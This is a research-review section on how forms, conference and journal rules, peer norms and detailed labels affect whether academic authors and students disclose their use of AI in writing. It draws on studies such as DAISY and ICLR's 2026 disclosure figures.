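Writers seem to disclose most when a publisher or conference expects it and gives them a set place to do it. One large AI conference did both for 2026, and 64% of its submitted papers included a disclosure statement. There seems to be no controlled experiment showing that any measure increases disclosure. Most research on remedies looks at what a statement contains or how willing people say they would be to write one.

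### A form that asks the questions

Ahmetoglu and colleagues built DAISY, an online form for academic authors. Authors rate how much AI helped with generating ideas, coding, analysis, drafting, figures and tables, and language editing. They choose none, low, medium or high for each and can add a note. After they answer further questions about the tools and who checked their output, the form produces a statement they can edit.

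In a test of DAISY, 31 academics each chose a paper they had done much of the writing for. They wrote a disclosure statement unaided, then filled in DAISY for the same paper. Most used AI often, but 16 had never written such a statement. The researchers checked each statement for six elements that publishers ask for.

| | Written unaided | DAISY's automatic version | DAISY's version after editing |
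|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 260 | 388 | 388 |
| Elements included, out of 6 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Named the purpose of the AI's help | 77% | 84% | 77% |
| Showed where in the paper AI had helped | 16% | 81% | 74% |
| Showed how much AI had helped | 13% | 74% | 71% |
| Took responsibility for the content | 16% | 81% | 77% |
| Comfort with submitting it (0 to 10) | 6.7 | 7.2 | 8.0 |

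The form partly causes the increase, because it asks for these elements and adds them to the text. Ahmetoglu and colleagues acknowledge this and say they mainly wanted to know whether authors would remove the extra detail, which few did. Differences in comfort were not statistically significant (p = 0.137), so the extra detail doesn't seem to have made authors much more nervous, but no reviewer was going to read these statements.

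The unaided column is more surprising because participants had read a definition listing five of the six elements before writing, yet they still included fewer than two on average. Asking people about each part in turn apparently leads to much more complete disclosures than telling them what a disclosure should cover.

The questions in the DAISY form also led some people to recognize or report more AI use. One author's unaided statement mentioned only "grammar edits" by ChatGPT. With DAISY, the same author reported that AI had also drafted or rewritten text in a few places and generated or revised several figures or tables. Another participant had thought no disclosure was necessary, but decided while filling in the form that AI translation and advanced grammar checking counted. A form like this could therefore help people who would otherwise forget to disclose AI help or think it too minor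 to mention, but two examples can't show how often.

Everyone in the study had to write a disclosure statement, so the study can't show whether a form would persuade authors who don't disclose to start doing so. Participants also always wrote the unaided statement first, which gave them some practice before they used DAISY. A journal could run a better test by showing the form to a random half of its submitting authors and comparing how many in each half declared any AI use.

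The postcard studies come closer to measuring what people do. The share of people who named the AI rose from 23% to 74% when a menu replaced the empty author box. This fits the idea that people give credit more often when they can see the option, but other things changed besides the menu.

### Rules, and a place to follow them

Requiring authors to answer a question about AI use isn't enough to make disclosure common. The JAMA Network and the BMJ Group both do this when authors submit a manuscript, and only a few per cent declare any use.

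Students can be just as reluctant. King's Business School in London put a mandatory AI declaration on its coursework coversheet, and 74% of students didn't complete it, according to *Structuring Transparency* (2026). In interviews, students blamed fear of academic consequences, ambiguous guidelines, inconsistent enforcement and the influence of their peers. They felt that filling in the declaration was like admitting to plagiarism. Some of the 74% may have left it blank because they hadn't used AI. But *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites a small survey at a law faculty in which 71% of 94 respondents said they don't disclose AI use in their work.

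The conference with the 64% rate is ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Its 2026 policy required authors to disclose any use of a language model and, according to Mohapatra and Pruthi, encouraged them to do so in a separate section of the paper. Of 19,525 submissions, 12,577 contained a statement. Authors who didn't use AI had little to disclose, so the rate among those who did was probably at least 64%, unless many statements came from papers written without AI. At the cancer journals, which also had a disclosure rule, the rate among AI users was below 25%.

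The separate section may explain some of this difference. At EMNLP, where authors could disclose either in the main text or in a submission checklist, the rate was 40%. The disclosures there were also shorter, and 91% were only one or two sentences long. But the ICLR figure covers all submissions and the EMNLP figure only accepted papers, and the two conferences may attract different authors. Mohapatra and Pruthi also cite evidence that researchers in fields such as computer science are more open than others to using AI and disclosing it, so a medical journal that copied ICLR's design might get a much lower rate.

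Fear of punishment could be another reason. ICLR (2025) announced in a November blog post that it would reject papers without review if their authors had used language models extensively and not disclosed it. Authors had already submitted their papers by then, so the announcement can't explain the 64%, but they may have known that the policy allowed for penalties.

The penalty can't have reached many of the authors who left out a disclosure statement. According to ICLR (2026), the conference rejected 779 submissions without review, for all kinds of procedural and content violations. Another 6,948 submissions had no disclosure statement. Even if all 779 rejections had been for undisclosed AI use, they would cover only 11% of the papers without a statement. Nobody knows how many of the others had used AI.

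ICLR has since tightened its rules for the 2027 conference. The disclosure section is now mandatory and doesn't count towards the page limit, the submission form also has a question about AI use, and the paper template includes a sample statement. Repeating Mohapatra and Pruthi's count on the 2027 papers would let researchers compare disclosure at the same conference under a weaker and a stronger rule.

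Before-and-after comparisons of this kind are rare. One from the cancer journals concerns a ban on AI in peer review, not a duty to disclose. Evanko and Di Natale report that the number of reviews flagged for AI text fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of 2023, after the ban began, and then resumed its steady rise. They describe this as a drop of more than 50%, but it is about 26%, and counts this small can easily change that much by chance.

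Researchers may soon be able to better test whether journal policies affect disclosure. He and Bu collected policies in January 2025 and again in October, and found that nearly 800 more journals required disclosure by the second date. Researchers could compare disclosure rates at these journals before and after the change with rates at journals whose rules stayed the same. Because these journals all changed their rules within those nine months, this would largely avoid the missing policy dates in He and Bu's own analysis.

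Requiring disclosure doesn't make readers more forgiving, either. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), Schilke and Reimann found in experiments that disclosing AI use lowered trust whether it was voluntary or mandatory. A rule can make it riskier not to disclose, but a writer who follows it still loses some of the reader's trust.

### What other people do

Fang and Lee suggest that writers may disclose more when they see others doing it, and may think disclosure unnecessary when they see few people do so. This is plausible, but it is an untested part of a framework of possible influences. There seems to be no experiment in which writers learn how many of their peers disclose, or see a senior colleague disclose first.

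Telling authors how many of their peers disclose would probably work only where disclosure is already common. An AI conference could truthfully say that most submissions include a disclosure statement, but a medical journal would have to say that only a few per cent do. If Fang and Lee are right, learning this could lead some authors who now disclose to stop.

The closest evidence on how senior people influence disclosure comes from students. In *Examining EAP Students' AI Disclosure Intention*, students of academic English saw disclosure as less risky when their teachers openly discussed AI as a legitimate tool. They were also more willing to disclose when teachers clearly explained what they accepted. Each teacher handled this separately, so expectations could differ between a student's courses. Students with low self-confidence were sometimes still reluctant to disclose, even when their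 teachers were supportive.

*Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use*, a survey of 546 students, also found that those who felt psychologically safe, meaning that they could be open without being punished or humiliated, were more willing to disclose. Students felt safer when they thought the rules were fair and their teachers and university supported them.

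Both studies measured what students intended to do, and neither changed anything about the classroom. Students who are comfortable with disclosure may be more inclined to see their teachers as kind. Still, the explanation fits the students at King's, who had a compulsory form but feared the consequences of filling it in.

### Labels that describe what the AI did

Many writers worry that "I used AI" will make readers imagine the worst, so a more exact label might make them more willing to use one. The most detailed scheme is the one by Xexéo, which rates a text on six scales. Xexéo gives his own article the label (document, F4, G4, E3, I4, C2, T2). The first term shows that the label covers the whole document, and the others mean the following:

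| Code | What the scale measures | What the level means |
|---|---|---|
| F4 | Form: changes made after the first version | Restructured as a whole |
| G4 | Generation: how the text came about | Generated by AI over a long conversation |
| E3 | Evaluation: who checked it | A person reviewed all of it |
| I4 | Intent: what the AI was for | Help with ideas, framing or argument |
| C2 | Control: who directed the work | The author guided the AI |
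| T2 | Traceability: what records exist | Prompts or excerpts are available |

Unlike a single scale, this label can show that a text is almost entirely AI-generated and has still been carefully checked. For everyday use, Xexéo suggests giving only the first three ratings. He also proposes icons and ordinary prose for readers who don't know the codes.

The library post shows how hard the scheme would be to apply. The blogger's request to the chatbot is G2 if it counts as a simple prompt and G3 if her notes make it a detailed one. The AI's purpose is I2 if it transformed her existing text and I3 if it wrote something new. Her checking is E2 if she reviewed only parts of the post and E3 if she reviewed it all. On these three scales alone, she could honestly choose any of eight labels. Xexéo warns that more scales bring inconsistency, fatigue and false precision. He proposes the scheme but didn't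 test whether writers would use the labels or readers would understand them.

Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest a simpler option for research papers, a fill-in-the-blank template. Authors list the important tasks they did and didn't use AI for, describe how they checked the results and accept responsibility for the paper. The template follows what respondents to the researchers' survey wanted. In the survey, 71% expected a disclosure to include a statement of responsibility, but only 23% of disclosures at ICLR and 2% at EMNLP included one.

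It is uncertain whether readers judge a detailed label less harshly than a short one, but the most direct test suggests they don't. In the laboratory study by Prajod and colleagues, readers said they would subscribe to the news outlet after 50% of sessions without a notice, 44% of those with one-line notices and 28% of those with detailed ones. Trust in the articles fell only for lifestyle stories with a detailed notice. These figures come from 34 people. The researchers excluded six others who had missed the notice in at least one session, even though they had been told to read it.

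But the detailed notices also gave readers reason to think the AI had done more. For lightly edited articles, the one-line notice mentioned "an extra layer to the editing process", while the detailed one listed help with structure, language and fact-checking. Readers may have been reacting to the AI's larger role rather than to the detail. The detailed notices also included a promise that a human had reviewed the article, but this wasn't enough to offset readers' reaction.

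In experiments by Li and colleagues and by Schilke and Reimann, using AI only to edit or proofread didn't seem to lower an essay's marks, but it did seem to reduce trust in the person. The reason for using AI may also matter. In a study described in *Unspectacular Feed*, people responded better to AI-generated news images when the organisation said it was protecting someone's privacy than when it said it was saving money or gave no reason. They still trusted the organisation less than when it used photographs.

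Length might matter less if readers could choose how much to see. Of the 11 people in Prajod and colleagues' study who preferred one-line notices, eight suggested a short notice that readers could open for more information. The researchers didn't test this design. The blogger could easily use it by writing "AI helped draft this post" and linking to a paragraph about her notes, cuts and checks.

### When a measure backfires

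Any measure that gets only some AI users to disclose can reward the ones who don't. In the earlier invented example, where 60 of every 100 writers use AI, readers value unaided work at 100, disclosed AI work at 70, and every text at 82 if nobody discloses. Suppose a new rule leads 30 of the 60 AI users to disclose, and nobody catches the rest. Readers then value the work of the 30 who disclose at 70 instead of 82. A smaller share of the unlabelled texts is now AI-assisted, so readers value those texts at (40 × 100 + 30 × 70) / 70, or about 87. The 30 who ignored the rule each gain about 5 points, and so do the writers who never used AI.

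The rule therefore makes the unlabelled texts more trustworthy on average, but the whole loss falls on the honest writers, who lose 360 points between them. They have good reason to stop disclosing unless the publisher can also find some of the writers who hide their AI use, or readers come to mind disclosed AI help less. Fang and Lee similarly argue that penalties may lead some writers to hide their AI use more carefully if they think nobody can detect it.

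Disclosure may also hurt some groups more than others. An author who discloses that AI translated a paper may reveal to reviewers that English isn't her first language, and Mohapatra and Pruthi worry that this could reinforce existing bias. At the cancer journals, authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as other authors to have AI text in their manuscripts, so a disclosure rule affects authors elsewhere more. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that reviewers not see disclosures of language help until they have finished their reviews, which would still leave a record for readers.

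Authors also can't tell how disclosing AI use will affect a journal's assessment of their paper, because journals don't explain this, as Matsubara (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*. An author may fear that a well-written manuscript will get a lower score if she admits that AI polished it. Another author with important results but awkward English may fear that editors will ask why he didn't use AI. A journal could easily reduce this fear by stating publicly that it doesn't count disclosed language help against a paper, provided its reviewers follow that policy.

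Rules can also produce statements that comply without informing anyone. The identical disclosure in 95 ICLR submissions came from papers with no authors in common, and it included everything a reader might want, even a promise that the authors took full responsibility. ICLR's new sample statement could make such copying easier. University declarations have a similar problem. *Structuring Transparency* cites a study in which British cyber-security students mostly declared the same surface-level uses, such as editing and proofreading, and rarely explained how AI had affected their reasoning.

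DAISY's questions are harder to answer by copying, because each author has to choose a level for each activity. But its designers estimate that the questions take five to ten minutes to answer, and several academics who helped design it wanted something quicker, including one who said it "should not be another obstacle".

Disclosure can also protect a writer. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that a statement made in advance is evidence of how much AI the writer really used, in case a detector later flags the paper for breaking the rules. Publishers could offer honest authors this protection, for example by promising to consult the disclosure before acting on a detector's score. It would matter most to writers whose work is likely to be checked with a detector, and very little to someone with a personal blog.
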